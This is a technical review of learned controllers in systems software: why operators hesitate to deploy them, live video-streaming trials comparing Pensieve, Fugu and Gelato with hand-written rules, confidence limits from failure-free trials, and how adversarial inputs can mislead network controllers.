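# Trust in learned controllers for computer systems: worst-case guarantees, adversarial inputs and interpretability

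## Learned controllers and why operators hesitate to deploy them

In systems software, a controller is code that repeatedly makes the same kind of small decision while a system runs. In video streaming, it picks the picture quality of the next few seconds of video. In congestion control, it sets how fast a computer sends data into a shared network. A cache holds only a fraction of the items people request, so its controller chooses which one to drop when a new one arrives. A storage controller may predict that a drive will respond slowly and send the request to a copy of the data elsewhere, and a cluster scheduler decides which job runs on which machine. Few of these decisions matter individually, but a busy system can make thousands of them a second, and together they determine how well a service works and what it costs to run.

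Programmers have traditionally written these rules by hand, as ordinary code that does well enough in the conditions they had in mind. Such rules are called heuristics. Some are old. According to *LDOS*, a post on the blog of SIGOPS, a professional society for operating-systems researchers, Linux still schedules its processors with an algorithm from 1995 and sends network traffic using CUBIC, a rule it adopted twenty years ago. Many heuristics are also simple. Kubernetes, the most widely deployed software for running services across a cluster, decides by default how many copies of a service to run by comparing one measure of load with a threshold, according to *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026).

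A learned controller gets its rule from data or from trial and error instead of from a programmer. *Toward Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Systems with Concept-Based Explanations* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses Gelato as an example, a controller that chooses video quality on the live-television streaming platform Puffer. Puffer cuts each programme into short chunks and stores every chunk at several bitrates. A higher bitrate means more data and a better picture. Before each chunk, Gelato receives the size and quality of every version of the next five chunks, along with a record of the stream so far: the quality and size of past chunks, how long they took to arrive, how much video the viewer has in reserve, any stalls, and a score for the viewer's experience. These inputs are the state, the bitrate Gelato picks is the action, and the function that maps state to action is the policy. Gelato's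 policy is a neural network, a formula with a very large number of adjustable weights.

Reinforcement learning is a way of setting those weights by trial and error, usually in a simulator. After each action the controller receives a number, the reward, which for video might go up with picture quality and down with every stall. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is a reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Strictly, it raises the expected value of that sum, meaning its average over the situations that come up in training. (Some learned controllers skip the trial and error and fit a model to past records, as when a storage system learns to predict slow reads.)

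A heuristic reacts to current readings, and engineers have to retune it for each deployment. A learned policy can anticipate demand, adapt to its workload and handle choices that no simple rule captures, such as how to assign many jobs to many machines. Adoption has still been patchy. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) lists learned components that run in production, including a memory allocator, an eviction policy for a content-delivery network and a placement policy for virtual machines, but describes each as a narrow, expensive project that depended on a team who understood both the model and the system around it. Khilji and colleagues report that, after more than a decade of research, operators do not use reinforcement learning at scale to run services across clusters. Learned components that do reach production rarely run alone. *GenAI for Systems* (2026) describes production memory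 systems that surround them with rule-based checks and a trusted heuristic that can take over from the learned component.

### Why practitioners hold back

Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, give four reasons for the reluctance to deploy learned controllers in the kernel. On a slide for their conference talk, they summed up this reluctance as "Keep Your Damn Models Out of My Kernel!" The kernel is the core of an operating system. It allocates memory, processor time and access to devices, so a bad decision there can hurt every program on the machine.

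Their first worry is unsafe decisions on inputs that training did not cover. Training reduces a loss function, a single number that scores the model's errors, and one number can't easily capture every bad kernel state. Even with a perfect loss function, training seldom finds the best action for every input, and a kernel update can suddenly make the training data outdated. They cite a learned congestion controller whose use of the available bandwidth suddenly dropped and never recovered.

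Operators also hesitate because neural networks are opaque. When one behaves oddly, an engineer may be unable to tell why, and in a live system may be unable to recreate the exact inputs. Tan contrasts this with a heuristic, which an engineer can read and patch. Opacity is also a security problem, since a hostile program could feed the model patterns that lead it to make decisions that slow down neighbouring programs. Researchers have built tools to explain neural networks, but Patel and colleagues report that operators in networking also often decline to deploy learned controllers because they find them hard to interpret, debug and trust.

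The remaining two reasons are more mundane. They are the time a controller takes to run and the difficulty of gathering its inputs. Even a small neural network often takes longer to run than the operation it is meant to improve, such as a cache replacement, which finishes in nanoseconds. Tan points out that the overhead also includes gathering the inputs and acting on the output, so a controller can make better decisions and still slow the system down. The useful measurements are scattered across a kernel's subsystems (the Linux processor scheduler, for example, doesn't use information from the storage and network code), and collecting them requires extensive changes to complicated, critical code.

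Saxena and colleagues say that this list comes from their own experience and from conversations with other researchers and people in industry, not from a survey. They also propose a remedy, run-time guardrails that check a learned policy and act when a check fails, which addresses every item except the gathering of inputs. The *LDOS* post makes similar points but comes from the same project, so it adds little independent support. Tan's paper provides more. It also lists overhead, unfamiliar conditions and weak guarantees in rare cases, and adds that a fifty-line heuristic becomes a pipeline of training, monitoring and retraining that somebody has to maintain, and that few people have the skill in both machine learning and systems to do it.

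A discussion among Linux developers in February 2026 suggests another reason for hesitation, which is a lack of evidence that learned models are useful enough to include. Dubeyko (2026), in *Machine Learning (ML) library in Linux kernel*, proposed a common library for running models in the kernel. Corbet (2026) replied by asking for documentation and, more importantly, for a real user of the library. Kara (2026) did not object to a model outside the kernel choosing which parts of a disk to tidy up, but warned of a possible deadlock. A kernel that is short of memory may have to write data to disk to free some. If that write waits for the model's decision, and the model needs memory to decide, neither can proceed. Mason (2026) thought that BPF, an existing facility for loading small programs into a running kernel, would meet 99% of the need. Before discussing the proposal further, he wanted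 extensive data about some kernel component and a working prototype that made better decisions than the existing kernel. Corbet, Kara and Mason did not mention opacity or unfamiliar inputs. One email thread is thin evidence, but it is first-hand, and it gives some reason to doubt that kernel developers already accept the benefits and fear only the risks.

The closest thing to a proper survey of operators covers data-centre cooling and power equipment. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked 613 data-centre owners and operators which operational decisions they would allow an adequately trained AI to make. For analysing sensor data and ranking alarms, 71% said yes. Only 31% would let it adjust settings such as cooling temperatures within fixed ranges, down from 35% a year earlier, and 16% would let it change the configuration of mechanical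 and electrical equipment. The share who would allow none of these decisions rose from 6% to 9%. The percentages don't transfer to a congestion controller, because the survey covered different equipment and did not specify the kind of AI, but operators there are probably also more willing to let a model report than to let it act. *ARGUS* (2026) found a similar preference when it interviewed six practitioners about an AI assistant that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes clusters. They converged on read-only access by default, and one would have trusted the assistant fully if it had not recommended fixes.

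### A good average and a bad hour

Suppose a heuristic delivers 100 units of useful work an hour. A learned controller delivers 105 units an hour in 999 hours out of 1,000, and 10 units in the remaining hour. Over the 1,000 hours, the heuristic delivers 100,000 units and the learned controller delivers 104,905, nearly 5% more. The learned controller would still deliver slightly more than the heuristic if 52 of the hours were that bad.

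Operators, the people or companies that run a system and answer for its failures, hear about the one bad hour in a thousand, and that hour can be expensive. Among the 77 respondents who estimated the cost of their worst recent outage for Donnellan and colleagues, 71% put it at $100,000 or more, though the most common cause in that survey was loss of power, not a software decision. A failure can also set back automation more broadly. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (2026), a paper on running cloud networks with AI, warns that one visible failure can wipe out months of accumulated trust. This warning is drawn from practice and not from measurement, but few people who have been on call will find it surprising.

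Tan gives two reasons why training makes the problem worse. Rare events are also rare in the training data, so the model has little to learn from in the conditions that matter most. And because the loss is summed over all examples, the common ones dominate it. In the example above, completely fixing the disastrous hour would add 95 units to the total, while improving each ordinary hour by a tenth of a unit would add 99.9, so training favors the ordinary hours when it can't do both.

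Putting a heavy penalty on disasters helps only if the disasters occur in training. Khilji and colleagues also object to the approach on principle. They argue that the system must keep a promise such as "answer every request within 200 milliseconds", and that making the promise one term of a reward lets the controller trade it away for gains elsewhere.

Engineers use figures such as p99, the delay that 99% of requests stay under, to look past the average. But if traffic were steady, one bad hour in 1,000 would affect only 0.1% of requests, too few to show up in p99. Operators would like to know the controller's worst-case performance, which is how badly it can do in the least favourable conditions within a stated range. The range is necessary because no controller can send video over a cut cable.

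Generalisation is how well a controller performs in conditions absent from its training. The difference between those conditions and the training conditions is called distribution shift, and a software release, a marketing campaign or a large new customer can cause it. A learned index, which predicts where a record sits in a database, works very well while the data stay fixed, but slows down or needs extensive retraining as people add records. Good generalisation does not guarantee good worst-case performance. A controller may perform well on nearly every new network and still fail badly on one, while another with a guaranteed minimum performance may be mediocre everywhere.

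A controller can get poor results because it chose badly or because the conditions were hopeless. Regret separates the two by measuring the gap between what the controller achieved and the best possible result under the same conditions. If a phone's connection collapses, video quality will be bad whatever the controller does, so a controller that switches to the lowest quality at once has almost no regret. Regret is high when a controller lets the video stall on a fast, steady connection.

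### The stricter standard

Hand-written heuristics also perform badly at times. Saxena and colleagues point out that after decades of refinement, an operating system may still spend up to 500 milliseconds allocating a single large block of memory, starve a connection of bandwidth, or leave processor cores idle while tasks wait to run. The *LDOS* post describes a robot that navigated reliably until someone launched an object-detection program alongside the navigation software. The operating system then missed its scheduling deadlines and the navigation failed. In *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) similarly call hand-written policies brittle because they degrade when the workload, the hardware or the goal changes.

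So practitioners hold learned policies to a stricter standard than the code they already run, as Saxena and colleagues acknowledge. They compare these policies to driverless cars, which may be safer than human drivers but still face higher demands because they act on their own. They add that people need extra confidence before they will give up a heuristic they already have. These reasons explain the double standard more than they justify it. Tan's paper offers a stronger defence, which is that engineers understand the worst-case bounds of classical heuristics and can repair the code when it misbehaves. The point about repair seems right, but the point about bounds seems too generous to the heuristics, given those 500-millisecond allocations.

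Khilji and colleagues tested the common suspicion that learned controllers are more fragile than hand-written ones. They studied three well-known systems based on reinforcement learning: DeepRM, which divides resources among jobs; Decima, which schedules jobs made of dependent stages; and an autoscaler by Rossi and colleagues, which adds and removes copies of a service. Before running any experiments, they registered nine predictions that the learned policy's performance would degrade more than that of a hand-written one under stale measurements, workloads with more extreme values, or small input distortions chosen to mislead the learned policy. Seven of the nine predictions failed.

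With measurements ten seconds old, the Rossi autoscaler beat the threshold rule that came with its simulator by 965 units of cost. Most of that lead came from the threshold rule's failure, as it kept reacting to old readings and swung between the smallest and largest number of copies. Khilji and colleagues then built a second rule to the Kubernetes specification, which ignores deviations under 10% and waits 300 seconds before removing copies. Against that rule, the autoscaler's lead shrank to 23 units. In the other three conditions, including the one with no disturbance, the Kubernetes-style rule had the lower cost.

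Decima did better, beating a stronger classical scheduler in all four conditions, although under a milder delay even a weak static rule beat it. The code its creators released cannot reproduce the 21% improvement they published; its margin over the best classical scheduler in that code was 3.0%. DeepRM kept its overall lead even though the distorted inputs changed its preferred action in about 70% of states. The reason is unclear. Khilji and colleagues tested only one explanation, that many of its actions are interchangeable, and their results did not support it.

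Whether the stricter standard is fair therefore depends a good deal on which heuristic the operator would replace. A crude threshold rule can fail as badly as any neural network, but a learned controller has little room to improve on a well-tuned one. These comparisons also took place in simulators, which model queues and arrivals but leave out the contention between programs and the brief bursts of load that dominate performance in production.

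## Video streaming on Puffer: simulator results against a live trial

Adaptive bitrate selection (ABR) chooses a bitrate for each chunk of a video. Downloaded chunks wait in a buffer until they are played. Each second of playback removes one second of video from the buffer, and each new chunk adds its own length. A four-second chunk that takes three seconds to download therefore leaves the buffer one second fuller, and one that takes six seconds leaves it two seconds emptier. If the buffer runs out, the picture freezes until the next chunk has fully arrived.

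The controller has to choose each chunk's quality before the download starts, when the speed of the connection during the download is still unknown. A large chunk that drains the buffer also leaves less protection against stalls while later chunks download. Viewers dislike sudden jumps in quality too, so a controller that adjusts quality with every change in the network can annoy them even without causing a stall.

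There are several hand-written rules for choosing video quality. Buffer-based control picks low quality when the buffer is nearly empty and high quality when it is comfortably full, without forecasting the network. Model predictive control (MPC) forecasts throughput (the rate at which data arrives) by averaging the throughput of the last five chunks. It then works out how different quality choices for the next five chunks would affect the buffer, applies the first choice in the best plan, and plans again after that chunk. A cautious variant, RobustMPC, lowers its forecast according to its largest recent error.

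### Pensieve

*Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017) replaced these rules with a neural network. Before each chunk, Pensieve receives the throughput and download time of the last eight chunks, the size of every version of the next chunk, the seconds of video in the buffer, the number of chunks left in the video and the last bitrate it chose. It returns a probability for each of six bitrates: 0.3, 0.75, 1.2, 1.85, 2.85 and 4.3 megabits per second (Mbps).

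Training on real downloads would have been far too slow, so Mao and colleagues wrote a simulator. It calculates download time by dividing the size of the chosen chunk by the throughput in a trace, which is a recording of a real connection. Then it updates the buffer and counts any stall. This method is crude, but it can simulate 100 hours of video in ten minutes. The traces came from American home broadband, recorded by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and from mobile devices on Norwegian buses and trains. Mao and colleagues left out connections averaging more than 6 Mbps, where the highest bitrate is nearly always the right choice.

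After a batch of simulated decisions, training changes the network's weights θ by the rule

θ ← θ + α Σ ∇ log π(s, a) · A(s, a)

where π(s, a) is the probability of choosing bitrate a in state s, ∇ log π(s, a) is the direction in which to move the weights to raise that probability, and α sets the size of the step. A(s, a) is the advantage, or how much more total reward the choice led to than the policy's average choice in the same state. Choices with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely. An additional term keeps the choices fairly random early in training, so that the network tries bitrates it would otherwise neglect.

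The reward for one chunk is

reward = R − 4.3 × T − |R − R′|

where R is the chosen bitrate in Mbps, T is the stall in seconds and R′ is the previous bitrate. One second of stall therefore cancels the whole value of a chunk at the top bitrate. (Mao and colleagues also trained versions with two other rewards, one of which strongly favours high definition.)

Suppose chunks last 4 seconds, the buffer holds 5 seconds, the connection delivers 1.9 Mbps and the last chunk's bitrate was 1.85 Mbps. A chunk at 2.85 Mbps contains 4 × 2.85 = 11.4 megabits and takes 6 seconds to arrive. The buffer empties after 5 seconds, so the viewer waits 1 second, and the reward is 2.85 − 4.3 − 1.00 = −2.45. A chunk at 1.85 Mbps contains 7.4 megabits and arrives in 3.9 seconds, with no stall and no change of quality, so the reward is 1.85. Dropping to 1.2 Mbps also avoids a stall, but the reward is only 1.2 − 0.65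 = 0.55.

Staying at 1.85 Mbps looks obvious only because the example gives the throughput. If the connection slows to 1.2 Mbps during the download, the same chunk takes 6.2 seconds to arrive, playback stalls for nearly 1.2 seconds, and the choice scores about −3.2, while the cautious choice still scores 0.55. Much of the controller's job is to judge that risk using the last eight chunks, and what it learns depends on how often connections slowed like this in the training traces.

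Mao and colleagues report that, on traces held back from training, Pensieve earned average rewards 12% to 25% above the best existing controller and within 9.6% to 14.3% of an impossible controller that knows all future throughput. A version trained only on artificial traces still beat RobustMPC. Pensieve also outperformed the other controllers in a very small live test, which played one video ten times with each controller over a cellular connection, a coffee shop's Wi-Fi and a link between Shanghai and Boston.

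### The randomised trial

Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in situ*, ran a much larger trial. They built Puffer, a free service that streams six American channels. Its server assigned each visit at random to one of several controllers, and viewers did not know which one they had. Between January 2019 and February 2020, Puffer streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 registered users. The main comparison of five controllers used 13.1 years of that video across 637,189 streams, or roughly 2.6 years for each controller.

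Two of the five algorithms were learned at least in part. Pensieve uses a neural network to choose the bitrate, while Fugu, which Yan and colleagues designed, uses one only to forecast download times. The other three were MPC, RobustMPC and BBA, a version of buffer-based control. Yan and colleagues measured picture quality in decibels (dB) using SSIM, an index that compares the compressed picture with the original.

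| Controller | Time stalled | Picture quality | Average change in quality between chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 0.74 dB |
| MPC | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 0.79 dB |
| BBA | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 1.11 dB |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 1.05 dB |
| RobustMPC | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 0.98 dB |

The 95% confidence intervals on stall time ran from ±13% to ±21% of each controller's mean. Even at ±13%, Pensieve's interval (about 0.15% to 0.19%) overlaps BBA's (about 0.17% to 0.21%), so the trial gives little reason to think that Pensieve stalled less. Pensieve's picture quality was 0.3 dB worse than BBA's, though Yan and colleagues show the intervals for quality only as error bars on a chart. MPC had better picture quality than BBA but stalled more, while RobustMPC stalled the least and had the worst picture. Only Fugu did better on both measures than BBA, the sort of old, simple rule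 that researchers usually include as a baseline.

The comparison was a little unfair to Pensieve. Its reward counts bitrate rather than SSIM, and it was the only one of the five controllers that did not receive the SSIM of upcoming chunks. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a version with that information might do better. But BBA also delivered a higher average bitrate than Pensieve, so the mismatch in goals can't fully explain why Pensieve did worse.

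### Why the intervals are so wide

Even two and a half years of video provides little data on stalls. Only 4% of the streams had any stall, and all the stalls in the five-way comparison add up to 7.9 days. A few viewers account for a lot of that time. Distributions like this are called heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but large enough to dominate the total.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 ten-minute streams, 960 never stall, 39 stall for 2 seconds each, and one, on a failing connection, stalls for 300 seconds. The total stall time is 378 seconds, but it would be only 78 without the failing connection. If two identical controllers each served 1,000 such streams and only one of them, by chance, got the failing connection, that controller would appear to stall almost five times as much.

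Halving the confidence interval for an ordinary average takes four times as many independent streams. Heavy tails make the interval wide to begin with because streams vary so much, and a small sample may contain none of the extreme cases and so understate that variation. Yan and colleagues calculated their intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many artificial samples from the recorded streams and measuring how much the result varies between them. They estimate that it takes about two stream-years of data to reliably tell apart two controllers whose true performance differs by 15%.

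That casts doubt on many earlier papers, which claimed gains of 10% to 15%, 3.2% to 14% and, for Pensieve, 12% to 25%, from simulations or from live tests lasting hours or days. A simulator avoids the noise by running every controller on the same traces, but its precise results can mislead if those traces leave out conditions that matter. Live tests can be too noisy even when they are large. A test of a Pensieve-like controller on 30 million Facebook streams detected no change in stall time beyond the noise.

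### From the emulator to the internet

To find out why their results differed from the 2017 results, Yan and colleagues built a test much like Mao's, with real browsers playing a clip over replayed FCC traces. In that setting Pensieve stalled the least and MPC had the best picture, much as earlier papers would suggest, but the ranking on the live site was different. They also trained a copy of Fugu in this emulated setting, and with real viewers it did far worse than every other controller.

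One possible cause was the choice of traces, because connections in the FCC data differ markedly from those of Puffer's viewers. Yan and colleagues therefore trained a new Pensieve on traces from Puffer and ran it live for a month. It performed better than the original but still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu. Training on traces from the right population was therefore not enough to match those two schemes, at least for Pensieve as they trained it.

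Replaying a trace also omits some features of a real connection. Throughput depends on chunk size, partly because the sending software speeds up gradually, so a small chunk may finish before it reaches full speed. Delays vary, and other traffic competes for the link. Mao and colleagues' simulator assumes that each download uses all the throughput in the trace. They addressed part of this problem by recommending a server setting that makes the assumption more accurate. Pensieve also had to handle many videos on Puffer, whereas most of its original evaluation used one.

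### Fugu: learning only the forecast

Fugu keeps MPC's planner but replaces its throughput forecast with a small neural network that predicts download time. For each version of an upcoming chunk, the model takes that version's size, the sizes and download times of the last eight chunks, and statistics from the server's network connection, such as the round-trip time. It outputs a probability for each of 21 ranges of download time, from under 0.25 seconds to more than 9.75 seconds.

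The planner then looks five chunks ahead, about ten seconds, and chooses the plan with the highest expected score. The score for each chunk is

Q − |Q − Q′| − 100 × max(T − B, 0)

where Q is the chunk's SSIM, Q′ that of the chunk before it, T the download time and B the number of seconds in the buffer. After sending one chunk, the planner starts again with fresh measurements.

The probabilities matter because a single forecast leaves out the bad cases. Suppose the buffer holds 5 seconds, and a chunk has a 90% chance of arriving in 4 seconds and a 10% chance of taking 9. Neither the most likely download time, 4 seconds, nor the average, 4.5 seconds, would cause a stall. But the expected stall is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 seconds, which lowers the expected score by 40 points, much more than the few decibels a better picture could add. When Yan and colleagues ran a version of Fugu that used only a single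 forecast, it stalled for five times as long as the full version. A version with a linear model in place of the neural network stalled for 2.5 times as long.

Dividing the work this way also makes training easier. Pensieve has to learn what would have happened if it had chosen differently, which requires a simulator or a great deal of live experimentation. Fugu's network only has to predict download times, which can be measured a few seconds later whichever controller made the choice, so every stream on Puffer is usable training data. Yan and colleagues call this learning in situ, because the data come from the environment where the controller will run. They retrained the network every day on the previous two weeks of data, but versions up to eleven months old performed just as well.

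Fugu's viewers stayed on the site for 33.6 minutes on average (±0.9), compared with 30.8 to 32.1 minutes (±0.8) for the others. The whole difference came from sessions longer than three hours, and Yan and colleagues say they don't fully understand it, so it isn't proof that people noticed the better video.

### Gelato and the reversal

By 2020, evidence from Puffer suggested that reinforcement learning in a simulator was a poor way to build a streaming controller. In *Practically High Performant Neural Adaptive Video Streaming*, Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provided contrary evidence with Gelato, the Puffer controller whose inputs we used as an example earlier. Like Pensieve, Gelato picks the bitrate itself and learned to do so in simulation.

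Patel and colleagues thought the mix of training traces was a large part of the problem. In two months of Puffer data from 2021, fewer than 6.5% of the traces had an average throughput below the bitrate of the highest-quality video. On nearly all the others, a controller can always request the highest quality and rarely cause a stall. Random sampling therefore gives the controller few examples of the hard connections, where most stalls occur.

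Their remedy, called Plume, changes which traces the simulator replays. It first describes each trace by features such as its average throughput and how much it fluctuates, and discards the features that do little to tell traces apart. Next it groups similar traces into clusters. Finally it gives each cluster a sampling weight equal to one divided by its share of the data. If the shares of k clusters are f₁, f₂, …, fₖ, the new share of cluster i is

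(1/fᵢ) × fᵢ ÷ k = 1/k

so every cluster comes up equally often. With three clusters that hold 90%, 8% and 2% of the traces, each would supply a third of the training, and the rarest kind of connection would appear about 17 times as often as before. A second version of Plume adjusts the weights during training, towards clusters where the controller seems to have the most left to gain. It helped in artificial tests where the training traces differed greatly from the test traces, but on Puffer's traces the simple version did about as well, so Patel and colleagues used that one live.

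Patel and colleagues ran the live comparison from October 2022 to October 2023. Together, the controllers streamed 58.9 years of video to more than 280,000 viewers. Gelato spent 81% less time stalled than BBA, 78% less than a version of Fugu trained in February 2019, and 75% less than CausalSim, a buffer-based rule tuned in simulation. Its picture quality was also higher, by 0.15, 0.12 and 0.28 dB respectively. The team describes Gelato as the first controller on Puffer with statistically significant improvements in both quality and stalls. In an earlier run of 25.5 stream-years, Gelato also beat the original Fugu, which was retrained daily.

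Patel and colleagues also ran a copy of Gelato trained on randomly sampled traces, which gives a rough estimate of how much of this improvement was due to Plume. Compared with CausalSim, the copy had 45% less stall time and 0.27 dB better picture quality, while the version trained with Plume had 75% less stall time and 0.28 dB better picture quality. Plume therefore cut the remaining stall time by more than half but added almost nothing to picture quality.

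The rest must come from other differences between Gelato and the older controllers. Gelato's reward uses SSIM, with the same weights as Fugu's. Its inputs include SSIM and a longer record of past stalls, and they cover five future chunks instead of one. Its network design is also different. Pensieve's design improved when Patel and colleagues trained it with Plume in simulation, but it still performed worse than Gelato.

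Patel and colleagues trained four copies of Gelato from different random starting points and put the best one on Puffer, so a typical training run might do somewhat worse. Gelato's quality also varied more from chunk to chunk than Fugu's, 0.77 dB against 0.53. But a difference of around 75% in stalls is far larger than the effects that noise had hidden in 2020, and it lasted for a year. A controller trained in a simulator can clearly beat good heuristics when streaming to real viewers. Patel and colleagues note that Plume does not make the simulator more realistic and can't help with conditions missing from the traces.

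### Away from Puffer

Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Wild*, put streaming servers in São Paulo, Zurich, Mumbai and Ohio and paid 11,156 people in 93 countries to watch, recruiting them through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. They compared Fugu, BBA, Gelato and the copy of Gelato trained on random traces, again with random assignment.

The ranking changed completely. Gelato's stall ratio was 277% higher than Fugu's, and the random copy's was 265% higher. BBA matched Fugu on stalls but had worse picture quality. When video was streamed from the São Paulo server, it stalled more than 3% of the time under each of the two reinforcement-learning controllers. On Puffer, however, both were still ahead of Fugu in data from March 2025.

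Hoffman and colleagues attribute this to Puffer's narrow scope, with one server at Stanford and only American viewers. They also suspect survivorship bias, since people with bad connections may give up on the site, leaving an audience that is easy to serve. As evidence, they cite the 2019 version of Fugu, which stalled about half as much in February 2025 as in February 2019 without retraining. That fits their explanation, but American connections probably also got faster over those six years.

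Their own test has weaknesses, and they call the results preliminary. It collected only 510 hours of video, 302 of them from Zurich and 20 from Mumbai. The average viewer watched for 2 minutes 45 seconds, which is shorter than the shortest trace in Gelato's training data, so the results depend heavily on the start of a stream, when the buffer is still filling. Short sessions, rather than geography, may therefore explain some of the gap. Still, detecting a fourfold difference takes much less data than the two stream-years needed to detect a 15% difference. It is reasonable to believe both that Gelato was better for Puffer's viewers and that it was worse for this other group.

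*ReForge* (2026) describes a system in which a language model keeps revising a set of streaming rules as new networks appear, and checks the simulator against an ordinary browser player. On 27 traces from nine datasets, the revised rules scored 2.52 in the browser, RobustMPC 2.31 and Pensieve 1.86, the same order as in the simulator. This suggests that simulators model the video player well enough. But the browser test used the same kind of recorded traces to slow down each download, so it can't show whether the traces resemble real viewers' connections. Pensieve finished below RobustMPC, the reverse of the 2017 result.

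*NSMA* (2026) criticises how researchers choose those traces. Researchers usually test generalisation by training a controller on one dataset and trying it on another, but according to *NSMA*, neither a dataset's name nor its summary statistics predict how difficult the transfer will be. Two connections with the same average can behave very differently from moment to moment. The paper proposes reporting this moment-to-moment behaviour, which it calls texture, for each trace, and evaluating a controller at every stage of training instead of only at the end. Its controller beat the alternatives on eight unfamiliar environments and in a real player. It is not yet known whether texture would have predicted a failure like the one in São Paulo.

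### What a clean record can prove

The trials so far compare averages. An operator may also want to know what to conclude if a trial has no instances of a rare, severe failure, such as a player freezing for a full minute on a healthy connection.

Suppose the failure has probability p in each session and the sessions are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

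(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 clean sessions, an operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes three million clean sessions. A single failure in n sessions raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

The same arithmetic applies to the learned controller with one bad hour in every 1,000. If the bad hours occur independently, a 1,000-hour trial has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case the operator would see only the controller's better average.

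The formula assumes independence, which is a strong assumption for streams because a viewer who changes channel starts a new one on the same connection, and a connection that triggers a failure once may well do so again. Fugu served 132,621 streams in the five-way comparison. If none of them had shown a particular failure, the formula would put the limit on its rate at about 1 in 44,000. Counting Fugu's 49,960 visits instead is safer and gives about 1 in 17,000. That is still too optimistic, because Puffer's 314,577 visits during the experiment came from only 69,017 internet addresses.

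The limit also applies only to the population that the trial sampled. A year without failures on Puffer puts no bound on the failure rate among viewers in São Paulo, or on Puffer itself after its audience changes. Yan and colleagues concede that a single user on an unfamiliar network might send Fugu "into a tailspin" before anyone could retrain it. The calculation further assumes that network conditions arise by chance. Someone who searches for the conditions a controller handles worst, as researchers have done with Pensieve, can find failures that would never occur in millions of ordinary sessions.

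## Pensieve under adversarial network conditions

Much of the research on how small, chosen changes to an input can mislead a neural network grew out of work on image classifiers. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make such a network mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call these inputs adversarial examples. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that they work because a network combines many inputs, and tiny changes that all push the result the same way can add up to a large one.

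The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a model that is just a weighted sum of n features:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose someone may move each feature by at most e. To raise the score as far as possible, they raise every feature that has a positive weight by e and lower every feature that has a negative weight by e. Each change then adds e times the size of the weight, whatever its sign, so the total shift is

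e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) reports that Sage, a learned congestion controller, observes 69 features. With an average absolute weight of 0.1, moving each feature by e = 0.05 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 0.05 × 69 × 0.1 = 0.345. If the score measures one action's lead over another, and that lead was 0.3, the controller now picks the other action.

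Random errors of the same size have a much smaller effect, because most of them cancel. If every weight has size 0.1 and each feature moves up or down by 0.05 at random, the typical shift is 0.05 × 0.1 × √69, or about 0.04. A controller can therefore pass a test with random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the errors. With n inputs and weights of equal size, the worst shift is √n times the typical one. This ratio is about 8 for Sage's 69 features, 5 for the 25 numbers that Pensieve receives, and nearly 400 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. By this argument alone, a controller gives an attacker much less leverage than an image classifier does.

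Many neural networks behave like weighted sums when their inputs change only slightly. Their units typically output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs, so as long as the same units stay active, the whole network is linear and the argument holds. The argument shows only that a large shift in output is possible. A network with small weights, or one whose preferred action scores well above the others, may not change its decision. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) defines a controller as robust if moving every input by up to ε never changes the action by more than a chosen amount d. Proving that a real controller meets this definition is a separate problem, discussed later with congestion control.

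### False readings and hostile conditions

An image classifier processes each picture once, whereas a controller repeatedly measures a system that its own actions change. An adversary can therefore attack a controller in two ways.

One way to disrupt a learned controller is to alter the numbers it observes while leaving the network alone. A faulty sensor or a badly timed measurement can also do this by accident. Zangooei and colleagues point out that the inputs to these controllers are real measurements and always somewhat noisy. A video player that reports its buffer level to the server could report it falsely, and a user of a shared cluster could misstate how much work is waiting in the hope of getting more machines.

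The other way is to change the conditions themselves, which the controller then measures correctly. A competing flow can send bursts of traffic into a shared link, and another tenant on the same physical machine can time its work to create contention. Here too, there may be no attacker, as when a phone moves between cell towers.

Many false readings fed to a controller could never arise on a real link. For Pensieve, a past chunk's throughput multiplied by its download time has to equal the chunk's size. If a 7.4-megabit chunk arrived in 4 seconds, at 1.85 Mbps, raising both the throughput and the download time by only 5% implies a chunk of about 8.2 megabits, and the server may hold no version of that size. Hè and colleagues show that standard methods from image classification can change Sage's inputs to show a fully used link and massive packet loss where there is no congestion, a combination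 that no real queue can produce. Each set of readings must also be followed by another believable set, which depends on what the controller does in between. The only sure way to find out whether a sequence can occur is to run or model the whole control loop.

An adversary who changes the network is limited to physically consistent inputs, but a lying client can report anything. Code outside the neural network could give the operator a partial defence against such a client by checking that the reported size, speed and time agree.

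The linear argument explains the danger of false readings much better than the danger of hostile conditions. A drop in bandwidth from 50 to 5 Mbps is a large change to the input. If the controller then does badly, it is more likely because it forecast poorly or reacted too slowly, and a hand-written rule with no weights can make the same mistake.

### A second learner as the adversary

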